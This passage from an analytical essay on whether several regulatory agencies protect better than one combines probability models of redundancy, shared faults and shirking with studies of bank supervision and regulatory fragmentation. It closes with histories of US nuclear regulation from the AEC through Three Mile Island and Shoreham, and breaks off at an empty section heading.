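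If any agency can block a product's release but all must agree to withdraw it, a dangerous product has a 0.001 chance of reaching the market. If its danger becomes detectable only after release, it has a 0.271 chance of staying on the market.

### When agencies share a fault

All these figures assume that one agency's mistake does not make another's more likely. This is not true of agencies that rely on the same test data or the same developer's safety report.

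Suppose a shared fault, such as a bad laboratory test, makes all three agencies miss a dangerous product together with probability 0.02, while each agency's overall miss rate is still 0.1. In the remaining 98% of cases, each agency's own miss rate must be (0.1 − 0.02) ÷ 0.98 = 0.0816. The probability that all three miss the product is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816³ = 0.0205.

The three agencies now let through about twenty times as many dangerous products as they would if they were independent, though only about a fifth as many as one agency alone. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared fault. A fourth agency would reduce the joint rate only from 0.0205 to 0.0200. Halving the shared fault, while keeping each agency's overall miss rate at 0.1, would reduce the joint rate to about 0.011.

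Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA presentation, explains that no amount of redundancy can push the chance of total failure below the chance of a common-cause failure. Engineers often use the beta factor to measure the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. In the three-agency example, it is 0.02 ÷ 0.1, or 20%. Jones gives 10% as a typical figure for hardware, and says that when common causes matter, using more than two or three identical units usually adds little. Agencies that read the same studies and consult the same few experts could easily share more than 10% of their errors.

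Jones recommends using components of different designs from different manufacturers, separating them and avoiding shared controls. For agencies, this would mean separate data, methods and advisers, which is a problem for anyone who favours coordination. An error in the common inputs behind the joint car standards, for instance, could have affected both agencies' models, and if a single government laboratory missed a dangerous AI capability, every agency relying on its results could miss it too. Sharing information makes each agency better informed but can also make their mistakes more alike, so whether it helps overall depends on which effect is larger.

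### When each addition brings its own danger

A shared fault limits what extra agencies can achieve, but in the example it never makes three agencies worse than one. Three can be worse than one if each added agency could itself cause the disaster. Scott Sagan (2004), writing about guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, explained this danger with aircraft engines. A spare engine can keep a plane flying when the others fail, but it can also explode and destroy the other engines. In a passage that Farnam Street reprints, Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures are of this kind.

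If an engine fails with probability 0.1, which is far too high for a real engine, that share gives it a 0.04 chance of a destructive failure and a 0.06 chance of an ordinary one. A plane with n engines crashes if any engine fails destructively or if all of them fail in the ordinary way. The probability of a crash is 1 − 0.96ⁿ + 0.06ⁿ, which is 0.100 for one engine, 0.082 for two and 0.115 for three, so two engines are the safest of these options and three are the most dangerous. According to Sagan, Boeing did a similar analysis with realistic figures and gave its 777 two engines because three or more would have raised the risk of a serious accident.

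After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan warned that this could backfire, partly because each new guard might be an insider working with the attackers. If every guard has a 1% chance of being an insider, a force of five has a 4.9% chance of containing at least one, and a force of twenty has an 18.2% chance.

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Matthew Bunn replied that a larger force can also cope better with a traitor. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers is a serious problem, but one among twenty probably isn't. A larger force can also make sure that nobody does a critical job alone.

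A computer simulation by Navid Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, suggests that the danger of adding guards is greatest when managers' capacity to supervise them doesn't grow too. In the simulation, managers hired more guards whenever they thought security was too low. When their capacity for supervision stayed fixed, security improved at first but then fell, because the growing force became easier to infiltrate. When that capacity grew with the force, security reached its target. The inputs were assumptions, so the simulation can't be used to estimate how likely this is at a real site.

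For regulators, the closest parallel is probably secrecy. Every agency that receives the design of a dangerous pathogen could leak it, and the others can't undo a leak, however careful they are. Three agencies might therefore be safer than one for judging a product but riskier for storing information about it.

### When agencies rely on one another

Unlike the circuits in a brake system, officials are usually aware of their counterparts in other agencies. Sagan argued that engineers' models miss this difference. People who expect others to catch a problem may make less effort themselves, which he called social shirking.

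If each of the three agencies relaxes until it misses a dangerous product with probability m, all three miss it with probability m³. That is 0.008 at m = 0.2 and 0.027 at m = 0.3, so three agencies can relax considerably and still be safer than one careful agency with a miss rate of 0.1. They do worse than the careful agency only if each misses more than the cube root of 0.1, or about 46%. For two agencies, the threshold is the square root of 0.1, or about 32%.

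Whether agencies would relax that much depends on their incentives. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objected that earlier models took agencies' behaviour as given. In his model, a politician decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies choose their own policies or levels of effort, and may disagree with the politician about the goal. Ting found that redundancy can help a politician whose goals differ from the agencies'. A second agency can then protect against disagreement as well as against accidents, which was the benefit Landau described. But when agencies choose their own effort, each can leave the work to the others.

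A simpler example shows how this could make three agencies worse than one. Suppose an agency would lose 100 points a year in blame and other harm if every dangerous product got through, and proportionately less if some were caught. It also loses 20 points if it reviews products carefully, but then it misses only 10% of the dangerous ones. If it reviews them carelessly, it avoids that loss but misses 50%. An agency working alone expects to lose 10 + 20 = 30 points if it is careful and 50 if it isn't, so it takes care.

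Three such agencies might instead share the job, with any of them able to block a product. If two of them are careless, they both miss a dangerous product with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The third agency expects to lose 0.1 × 0.25 × 100 + 20 = 22.5 points if it is careful, and 0.5 × 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 if it is careless. If the other two are careful, it has even less reason to be careful itself. All three therefore choose to be careless and together miss 0.5³, or 12.5%, of dangerous products, compared with 10% for the single agency.

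The result depends on judging the agencies by their joint record. If each agency lost points for its own misses, even when another caught the product, it would face the same choice as an agency working alone. All three would then review carefully, and the joint miss rate would return to 0.001. The result would also change if careful review took much less effort, because at least one agency would then find it worth doing.

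Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* finds a related problem among legislators who oversee one agency. In the model, oversight takes resources, and whatever one legislator discovers leaks to the others. Depending on how many resources it takes, the legislators can do less oversight than would be in their joint interest. The logic resembles that of Buzbee's regulatory commons.

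Sagan's figures for shirking were also assumptions. As Bunn describes them, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are useless. Bunn showed how much the results depend on this rule by having each new guard reduce everyone's effectiveness by a percentage of its current level instead. The table gives the chance that at least one guard does the job.

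| Guards | Each addition costs 15 points | Each addition costs 15% | Each addition costs 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's rule, the best force has two guards. With a 15% reduction, it has about five, and adding more does little harm at first. With a 5% reduction, security quickly approaches 100% and stays there. Bunn thought a percentage rule more plausible, because many sites employ large forces and their managers evidently don't believe that the sixth guard makes the rest useless. But he stressed that no public data showed which curve was right.

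Bunn also pointed out that guards might be more effective in larger numbers. Some guards at American nuclear plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay and fight. An agency facing a powerful industry might likewise be bolder with another agency on its side. But Bunn also noted signs that hurried expansion of guard forces after 2001 had overtired some guards and weakened background checks.

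In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, shirking by itself wasted guards without reducing security, though it made the infiltration problem worse. But the result for shirking alone depends largely on his assumption that a guard's effectiveness never fell below 55%, which means managers can always make up for shirking by hiring more people.

Real failures can also be hard to interpret. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Donald Norman (2004) cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the craft. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, because each could rely on the others. If 100 reviewers each had an independent 10% chance of noticing the fault, the chance that all of them would miss it would be only about 1 in 38,000. So either their chances were much lower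 or their errors were connected. But the outcome would have been the same whether the reviewers all worked from the same misleading drawing or didn't bother to look, and the two problems have different remedies.

### When a backup encourages more risk

People may also take more risks because they trust the safeguards. Sagan called this overcompensation and thought it explained the Challenger launch. Each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber seals, and the second was supposed to hold if the first leaked. On the night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, the company responsible for the boosters, warned that cold weather might affect the first seal. According to a passage in Farnam Street, four senior Thiokol managers supported a delay until a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The cold made both seals less resilient, and both failed.

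Others have explained the launch differently. The official inquiry emphasised pressure to keep to the schedule, while Diane Vaughan argued that managers followed rules that had gradually come to treat risky flights as acceptable. Sagan replied that Vaughan doesn't explain why nobody asked for more time. His account fits what the managers said about the second seal, but schedule pressure and the gradual acceptance of risk could also have contributed.

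In the three-agency example, a shared fault leaves a joint miss rate of 0.0205, compared with 0.1 for one agency. If this improvement reassured developers so much that they submitted five times as many dangerous products, 5 × 0.0205 = 0.103 would get through for every one submitted before, leaving the public slightly worse off than with one agency and cautious developers. A fivefold increase seems extreme, but a smaller one would still cancel part of the gain.

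### Products that no agency reviews

The calculations so far assume that every dangerous product reaches all three agencies. Suppose instead that 10% of dangerous products fall in a jurisdictional gap, so no agency reviews them and all of them get through. The agencies miss 0.001 of the rest, so the total miss rate is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.1009. A single agency that reviewed every product and missed 10% of the dangerous ones would do about as well, so the gap cancels the gain from redundancy.

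Adding the shared fault raises the total to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0205 = 0.118, which is worse than the single agency. With that fault present, a gap of only about 8% would cancel the gain.

Adding agencies with the same limits on their powers would hardly help. If the original three are independent, a fourth reduces the total only from 0.1009 to 0.1001. Halving the gap reduces it to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.051. A government in this position should therefore next work out who is responsible for what, even though adding another reviewer might be easier to announce.

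But the comparison favors single-agency control, because one agency can have gaps too, as Davies's proposed department would. If the single agency had the same 10% gap, its total miss rate would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and three agencies would still be much safer. The gap counts against divided authority only if a single agency would have a more complete mandate.

### What the models need from the world

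Several of these results are theorems that hold whenever their assumptions do. Independent miss rates multiply, and a shared fault sets a minimum miss rate that extra agencies cannot lower. If errors are independent, requiring all agencies to object instead of giving each a veto makes wrong refusals rarer and wrong approvals more common. The 46% threshold also follows mathematically if the careful agency's miss rate is 10%. Ting's and Gailmard's conclusions are mathematical too, but they apply to officials with the preferences and costs that their models specify.

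The numbers are illustrations, including the 10% miss rate, the 2% shared fault, the 10% gap, and Sagan's 40% for engines and 15 points for guards. They show that an outcome is possible, but different numbers can reverse it. *Redundancy in Disaster Response Systems* (2017) notes that existing research offers contradictory theories of redundancy. Some of the disagreement may arise because writers assume different values for quantities they haven't measured.

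A government could measure some of them by giving several agencies the same test cases, some dangerous and some safe, and recording who objected to what. This would show each agency's two error rates and how often the agencies failed together. But the test would need many cases. If the true joint miss rate were 0.0205, a test with 100 dangerous cases would have a 13% chance of producing no joint misses, and it would take about 145 to bring that chance below 5%. Showing with similar confidence that the joint miss rate was below 0.001 would take about 3,000 dangerous cases without a joint miss.

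Bunn proposed something similar for guards, using the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already staged to see how performance changed with the size of the force. He wanted independent teams to design the exercises, because guards were unlikely to take seriously the idea that they might be shirking. But guards know when an exercise is taking place, which probably makes them try harder than usual. To detect shirking among agencies, it would be better to slip test cases into their ordinary work and compare how they do when they believe they are the only reviewer with how they do when they expect others to check.

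Test cases can't measure a jurisdictional gap because testers must send each case to an agency, and products in the gap never reach one. Officials would have to list hazards and check whether some agency had both the power and a clear duty to deal with each. They would also need to know how often dangerous products of each type appear, which is especially hard to estimate for a technology that has not yet caused a disaster.

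## What statistical studies of divided regulation found

Models of redundancy show what could happen when several agencies share a task. To find out how real agencies behave, economists and political scientists have studied the records of American banks, listed companies, statutes and federal programmes.

### One bank, two supervisors

Directly comparing banks under strict and lenient supervisors would be misleading, because weak banks may have chosen charters that put them under the lenient ones. Researchers could avoid this problem by using the Riegle Act of 1994, which led state and federal supervisors to take turns examining many state-chartered banks, every twelve months or, for smaller banks, every eighteen. The Federal Reserve takes the federal turn for banks that are members of the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) takes it for the rest.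 The turns follow a set schedule, so both supervisors examine each bank regardless of its condition.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare how the two supervisors rated the same banks. Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), based on the bank's capital, loans, management and three other features. Both supervisors apply the same rules, but according to a 2013 draft of the article, which covers examinations from 1996 to 2010, federal supervisors made 62% of all downgrades and state supervisors made 38%. The difference was larger at banks that the Federal Reserve examined, where it made 73% of the downgrades. Of the six features, the difference was largest for management, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

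State supervisors partly reversed these decisions, making 55% of the upgrades. On average, a bank's rating worsened by about 0.07 points after a first federal examination and improved by about 0.05 points after the state examination that followed. These averages are small because most examinations left the rating unchanged.

Banks also held more capital, reported more bad loans and earned lower profits during federal turns, but they did not lend less. Some seem to have started tidying their accounts two quarters before the federal examiners arrived. This would have improved their federal ratings, so the true difference in strictness may be larger than the difference in ratings.

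States whose supervisors were more lenient than federal supervisors had more bank failures, and their banks repaid less of the government's crisis aid. The FDIC also had to accept larger discounts when it sold the assets of troubled banks in those states. Among individual banks, Agarwal and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the past gap between federal and state ratings made a bank 40% more likely to become a "problem bank", one rated 4 or 5.

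This last result is weaker evidence than the difference in ratings. The calendar determined which supervisor examined a bank, but lenient supervisors were not spread randomly across states. State supervisors were most lenient where local unemployment was high, and a weak economy can also ruin banks. Agarwal and colleagues controlled for each bank's past ratings and for general disagreement between the supervisors, but they acknowledged that interpreting the result as causal requires further assumptions. Supervisors also assign the "problem bank" label themselves. The draft's abstract says that inconsistent supervision "adversely impacts" regulation, while the published abstract says only that it "may" do so.

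Concern for the local economy and a shortage of money and trained staff both seemed to contribute to state leniency. The study found no evidence that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs in the industry.

The rotation replaced a system in which both supervisors examined a bank every year. Agarwal and colleagues compared state-chartered banks before and after the change with similar banks whose supervision did not change. After the change, the state-chartered banks received better ratings, reported fewer bad loans and held slightly less capital. The researchers assumed that the stricter supervisor had prevailed under the old system. If so, the rotation halved the number of strict examinations.

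This matters for redundancy because two agencies that take turns provide less protection than two that both check. Suppose a strict supervisor misses 10% of serious problems and a lenient one misses 50%. If both examine a bank in the same year, make independent errors and can each act alone, together they miss 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. If only one examines it that year, with equal chances for each, the average miss rate is 30%. Supervisors may still find a problem at the next examination if it lasts another year, but they may not find one that develops quickly in time.

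### What fragmentation costs firms

Firms often complain that they have to satisfy too many agencies. In *Regulatory Fragmentation*, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025) estimated what this costs them, using the text of the Federal Register, where US agencies publish proposed rules, final rules, and notices of hearings and enforcement actions each day.

Their December 2022 draft explains the method. A computer program sorted the text from 1994 to 2019 into 100 topics by finding words that tend to appear together. For each topic and year, the researchers calculated the share of the words that each agency had written. They squared the shares, added them up and subtracted the total from 1:

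fragmentation = 1 − (sum of each agency's squared share)

If one agency writes everything about a topic, the score is 1 − 1 = 0. If one agency writes 75% and another writes 25%, the score is 1 − 0.5625 − 0.0625 = 0.375. Ten agencies with equal shares give a score of 0.9. Nuclear materials and aviation safety inspections were among the least fragmented topics, with scores between 0.34 and 0.38, while freedom of information scored about 0.95.

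The researchers then gave each listed company a score by averaging the topic scores, weighted by how much of the company's annual report concerned each topic. If a company devoted 60% of its report to a topic with a score of 0.4 and the rest to one with a score of 0.9, its score would be 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.6. They followed companies over time and compared them with others in the same industry, controlling for the amount of regulation each company faced.

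An increase of one standard deviation (0.027) in a company's score was associated with an increase in administrative and selling costs of 3.8% of a standard deviation. This is about one percentage point of the company's assets, or roughly $10 million a year for a company with assets of $1 billion. Productivity fell by 3.2% of a standard deviation the next year, and the return on assets fell by about 5% of a standard deviation. LeBow College of Business' *Regulators and Gatekeepers* (2023), a university summary of the draft, adds that sales grew "4.2% slower", but this is also a percentage of a standard deviation, not a fall of 4.2 percentage points in growth.

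Fragmentation was also associated with less competition. The same increase in the score was followed by 0.67 fewer companies going public in the industry and, counting all entries and exits, 6.1 fewer listed competitors, compared with a median of 26 per company. The published article also reports that small firms became more likely to leave.

Conflicting requirements seem to have cost firms more than duplicated ones. In the draft, Kalmenovitz and colleagues tested this by comparing companies that dealt mainly with topics on which agencies usually published documents together with other companies. The estimated effect of fragmentation on administrative and selling costs was 0.432 for the first group and 0.545 for the second. They conclude that policymakers should require agencies to coordinate and write rules together. But the effect was only about a fifth smaller in the first group, so most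 of the cost remained even where joint work was common. The comparison is rough, because companies in the first group still had to follow many rules that a single agency had written.

Similarly, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets* reports that fragmentation deters company takeovers, and attributes this more to conflicts between rules than to their strictness. For example, a company is harder to value when one agency demands disclosure and another demands confidentiality.

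Companies spent less on lobbying when their regulation became more fragmented, probably because it was less clear which agency to lobby. This could count in favour of divided authority, and it fits Freeman and Rossi's argument that several regulators are harder for an industry to influence than one. But lower spending doesn't show that the agencies made better decisions.

The measure is also limited because it counts words, not legal powers. Two agencies with the same power over a hazard get the same score as two with separate powers, although only the first pair provides a backup. The score can change even when the law doesn't. For instance, regulation of endangered species became more fragmented after the 2016 election, which Kalmenovitz and colleagues attribute to reduced funding for the agencies mainly responsible. Because fragmentation wasn't assigned to companies at random, some other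 change could have affected both the agencies and the companies' results. The researchers looked for sudden, large changes in fragmentation to study, but found none that affected enough companies strongly enough.

### Why laws divide authority in the first place

Farhang and Yaver (2016), in *Divided Government and the Fragmentation of American Law*, measured how American laws from 1947 to 2008 distributed the power to carry them out. In the average law, they counted about two and a half clauses that gave more than one body authority over the same regulatory activity. They found that Congress did not divide authority mainly where a hazard was complicated. If it had, divided fields would have been harder to regulate from the start, and comparing them with single-agency fields would be unfair.

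Farhang and Yaver found that Congress divided this authority more when the president's party did not control Congress. They explain this as a way for Congress to keep more control over how agencies apply the law. A Congress that distrusts the president has reason not to give all the power to one agency whose head the president appoints. They also found more division when the majority in Congress was less certain of staying in power. Ideological differences between the House and the Senate seem to matter too, since Congress concentrated authority more when the pivotal members of the two chambers were closer in ideology.

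The danger of a chemical or a machine does not depend on which party holds the White House. If the same hazard would get one regulator in some years and three in others, the number of regulators is a poor guide to what the hazard requires. This weakens any argument that existing divisions must be sensible because Congress chose them. It also weakens the argument that they must be mistakes, since a division made for political reasons can still provide a useful second check.

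The pattern is only an association. Laws also became more ambitious after the war, which probably explains some of the growth in divided authority. Researchers could use elections to compare similar hazards under different structures, but divided government affects more than the number of agencies. Farhang (2021), in *Legislative Capacity & Administrative Power Under Divided Polarization*, describes how Congress has increasingly designed laws to limit the power of presidents and agencies. Farhang adds that Congress also writes more detailed rules when it relies on lawsuits and courts to supplement or replace agencies. It would therefore be hard to separate the effect of having several agencies from the effects of stricter instructions and more lawsuits.

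### Regulators with other jobs

Some agencies regulate an industry while also doing other work, such as promoting it or collecting revenue from it. After the financial crisis, the 2010 Gulf oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident, policymakers reorganised the regulators to narrow their focus. They assumed, as many people do, that the other work had made these agencies worse at regulating. In *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan (2017) examined whether this is generally true, using statistics, a formal model and a detailed history of offshore oil regulation.

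Carrigan's statistical analysis used the ratings that the George W. Bush administration gave to nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. According to a Cato Institute review, he matched each programme to its agency and compared regulators that had other tasks with more traditional regulators and with agencies that did not regulate. He concludes from all three of his methods that combining regulation with other missions can sometimes be better than separating them. This challenges the habit of splitting an agency after every disaster, and it fits Biber's view that splitting a task moves the conflict between its goals without removing it.

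The ratings are the weak part of the comparison. The Cato review acknowledges the objection that a regulator might score well while destroying an industry or protecting established firms from competition. A programme with clear goals and good management might also rate highly even if it was poorly prepared for a rare accident. Agencies with several missions may have harder jobs to begin with, so a low rating could reflect the difficulty of the work rather than the combination of missions. Finally, Carrigan asks how many missions one agency should have, which is a different question from how many agencies should share one mission.

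### Cooperation that no law requires

American executive agencies issued almost 3,000 joint rules between 1997 and 2016, or about 150 a year, and most joint policymaking appears to have been voluntary. In the presidential terms that began in 1997 and 2001, about 36% of possible pairs of major agencies issued at least one joint rule, but that share fell to an average of about 12% in the next three terms.

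Joint rules take effort because staff from both agencies draft a rule, send it up each chain of command and then meet again to reconcile the changes, sometimes more than once. Agencies seem more willing to do this when they agree with each other but not with the president. Among pairs of agencies whose views were unusually far from the president's, a typical increase in agreement with each other raised the estimated chance of a joint rule from 24.5% to 33.3%. The agencies may hope that a joint proposal will be more persuasive, or at least that they will share the blame if the president objects. The White House office that reviews rules requested changes to joint rules about 13.5 percentage points less often than to other rules.

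For example, in 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Federal Emergency Management Agency wrote joint guidelines for reopening the economy during the coronavirus pandemic. The agencies recommended a slower return to normal than President Trump wanted, and his eventual plan was closer to what they had recommended.

These figures suggest that coordination doesn't always need a statute or a strong White House. But every pair of agencies that issued a joint rule between 1997 and 2012 had shared laws, so voluntary cooperation probably won't fill a gap where agencies have no powers. The records don't show for certain which joint rules were voluntary, or whether joint rules worked better than others. If agencies cooperate partly to resist a president, they may cooperate less now that presidents can dismiss the heads of most independent agencies.

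### What a clean safety record shows

None of this research measures how well divided authority prevents catastrophes. Agarwal and colleagues came closest by studying bank failures, but these were too rare for their test of individual banks, so they used problem banks there instead. That substitute is reasonable because problem banks have later failed often enough to show that the label is a useful warning. Nobody can check in this way whether a warning sign predicts a catastrophe that has never happened.

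Safety records can't show whether one agency or several coordinated agencies prevent disasters better either, since even a poor regulator will probably go decades without a disaster. If the chance of disaster each year is 1% under a single agency and 0.5% under several coordinated agencies, the chance of 20 years without one is about 82% (0.99²⁰) under the single agency and 90% (0.995²⁰) under the coordinated agencies.

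Suppose an observer doesn't know which of these two systems a country has and starts by considering them equally likely. After 20 years without a disaster, the observer should raise the probability of the safer system only from 50% to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.82), or about 52%. Becoming 95% confident that the country has the safer system would take about 585 years without a disaster, and even the safer system would have only about a 5% chance of lasting that long without one.

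A disaster would be stronger evidence, but it would not settle the question. The chance of at least one disaster in 20 years is 18% under the more dangerous system and 10% under the safer one. If one happened, the observer should put the probability that the system is the more dangerous one at about 66%. A government that abolished the system in response would still have about a one in three chance of abolishing the safer one.

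Comparing many countries would still take a long time. A standard statistical test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need roughly 4,500 years of records under each system, or 90 years from each of 50 countries. The systems would have to stay the same during that time, but a new technology changes much faster than this. The disasters would also have to be independent, and one engineered epidemic could affect every country at once.

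The lack of data on disasters makes the available evidence one-sided. Companies report their costs every year, so researchers can estimate what fragmentation costs them, but researchers can't observe the disasters it prevents. Suppose that dividing authority costs firms an extra $1 billion a year and reduces the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The reduction is worth the cost if a disaster would do more than $200 billion of harm ($1 billion ÷ 0.005). If dividing authority reduced the chance by only 0.05 percentage points, the harm would have to exceed $2 trillion, and if it increased the chance, no amount of harm could justify the cost. Kalmenovitz and colleagues' method could help estimate the $1 billion, but none of these studies estimates the change in risk.

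## Nuclear power and early genetic engineering as tests of the alternatives

Two American technologies provide a rough test of the alternatives to coordinating several agencies. From 1954 a single agency controlled civilian nuclear power, and from 1974 molecular biologists tried to regulate their own experiments in genetic engineering. In both fields people feared a catastrophe before one had happened. Case histories can show what officials knew, what they decided and who could have stopped those officials, although counting disasters can't show which structure prevents them.

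Two cases can refute the claim that a single agency, or a profession, will always provide adequate oversight. They can't show how often either would fail, or how a different regulator would have performed in the 1950s. The hazards also differed. A reactor is large, expensive and fixed in place, while a biologist could make a new organism on a laboratory bench. This difference matters for anyone applying lessons from these cases, including the many writers on AI who draw on nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so.

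### The agency that did both jobs

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a near-total government monopoly on nuclear technology, mainly for weapons. In 1954 it opened the technology to private companies and also made the AEC responsible for encouraging a civilian nuclear industry and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*, concludes that the AEC put its military and promotional work first and gradually lost the public's trust as a regulator as a result.

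The conflict became public in 1956. A group of utilities wanted to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The design was more complex and less familiar than those other companies had proposed. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported privately that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional committee that he intended to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners then approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the group settle the safety questions before it received an operating licence. They refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan.

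One of the three, Harold Vance, admitted they would not ordinarily issue a permit with so much unresolved, but he thought waiting might delay a very important programme. Walker doesn't accuse such officials of ignoring safety. Their staff wrote careful rules, and they never promised that accidents couldn't happen. But safety was largely a matter of judgement, and they found it easier to assume that someone would later solve a technical problem than that companies would build reactors. An agency responsible only for safety would have had less reason to mind the delay.

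The reactor, Fermi 1, partly melted in October 1966 after a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant, although little radiation escaped. The plate was part of a safety feature that the builders had added late, at the urging of the same expert committee, which complicates the claim that the experts were right all along.

Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which supervised the AEC, were furious about the secrecy. Their staff considered separating promotion from regulation but advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Instead, in 1957 Congress gave the expert committee a permanent basis in law, required it to publish its reports on licence applications, and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because they came in a bill it badly wanted, under which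 the government would cover $500 million in accident claims beyond the $60 million that private insurers offered. The Joint Committee was a weaker check than these changes suggest, however, because it was also pressing the AEC to get reactors built faster and so had the same reason as the agency to be optimistic.

The AEC also controlled most of the research on reactor safety. If a reactor lost its cooling water, an emergency system was supposed to flood the core, and the AEC planned a test reactor to check that it would work. But it diverted money from that project to developing breeder reactors. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran smaller tests with an electrically heated core nine inches long. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it ran out through the break that had caused the leak.

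The model was so unlike a real reactor that the test proved little about real ones, but nobody had predicted the result. The AEC tried to keep the news from the public, and even from the Joint Committee, while it wrote interim rules. When word got out, the AEC had to hold hearings that took 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages. The final rule made only small changes, though Walker considers them important. The secrecy probably did more damage than the test, and the AEC could keep the results secret because no other agency had them.

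Putting one agency in charge didn't prevent jurisdictional gaps either. Nuclear plants released enough warm water into rivers and lakes to threaten fish, and in the late 1960s critics demanded that the AEC set limits. It replied that the law let it regulate only radiation, and the Justice Department and the courts agreed. The AEC then opposed bills that would have given it this power without imposing the same conditions on coal and oil plants, because it feared that nuclear power would become less competitive. At first no agency held the power, which is the kind of gap Gersen describes, but the AEC's reluctance to acquire it is closer to the problem Buzbee describes.

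### The split, and what Three Mile Island revealed

By the early 1970s, critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The industry's supporters also had complaints, and after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and presumably do it faster. Supporters and critics hoped for nearly opposite results, but according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, they agreed that separate agencies should promote and regulate nuclear power.

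President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974, and two new agencies began work the following January (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over the AEC's other work. The latter agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

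On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the signs and cut the emergency cooling to a very low flow, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The containment building held, and only about 15 of the roughly 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor escaped.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, appointed by President Carter, found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given priority to overall safety. One NRC commissioner thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The inquiry also criticised how the NRC handled faults common to several plants. Once officials labelled such a problem "generic", they could finish licensing an individual plant without solving it.

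GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review of eight investigations, found that the NRC had known of many of the deficiencies for some time but had considered most of them unimportant, given its approach to licensing. Walker adds that similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the information together and passed it on.

The split removed the duty to promote nuclear power but not the habits that had formed around it, which fits Carrigan's doubts about reorganising regulators after a disaster. The split may still have helped. After the accident, the NRC stopped issuing operating licences for almost a year, tightened operator training and stationed at least two inspectors at every site. The AEC might have found a pause harder to accept because it also had to build up the industry. The inquiry recommended going further by replacing the five commissioners with a single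 administrator, but Carter kept the commission and strengthened its chairman.

### Shoreham and the world outside the fence

The accident also showed that the NRC could not manage an evacuation alone. Officials had been confused about whether and how to evacuate the area, and the NRC had no police or buses. Carter gave the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) the lead on emergency planning outside the plants. The NRC, which alone could license reactors, then made its licences depend on an evacuation plan for the area within ten miles of each plant. Utilities had to prepare these plans with state and local police, fire and civil defence authorities, which the NRC did not control, and both the NRC and FEMA were to evaluate them.

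The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island was nearly finished in 1983 when Suffolk County decided that no evacuation could work and refused to take part in emergency planning. New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, took the same position, and the state stayed out of the drills. The plant's supporters pointed out that the plan did not require evacuating the whole island. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed Shoreham for low power and, in April 1989, for full power, but by then the utility had agreed with the state to close it in return for concessions. The plant had cost more than $5 billion and never operated commercially.

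Massachusetts tried the same tactic against the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, whose ten-mile zone includes Massachusetts beaches. In 1988 the NRC responded with what it called a realism rule. The NRC assumed that in a real emergency state and local officials would do their best to protect people, whatever they had said beforehand. It and FEMA could therefore evaluate a plan written by the utility when local officials would not take part. Seabrook got its operating licence in 1990.

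States acquired something close to a veto over reactor safety, which Congress had not intended, because the safety plan needed their work. Any agency that depends on another's staff runs the same risk of being blocked. Whether New York's refusal protected people or wasted a sound plant depends on whether the area around Shoreham could have been evacuated in time, which was never tested. The realism rule ended the deadlock, but people who have never practised a plan will probably carry it out badly.

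### When the industry inspected itself

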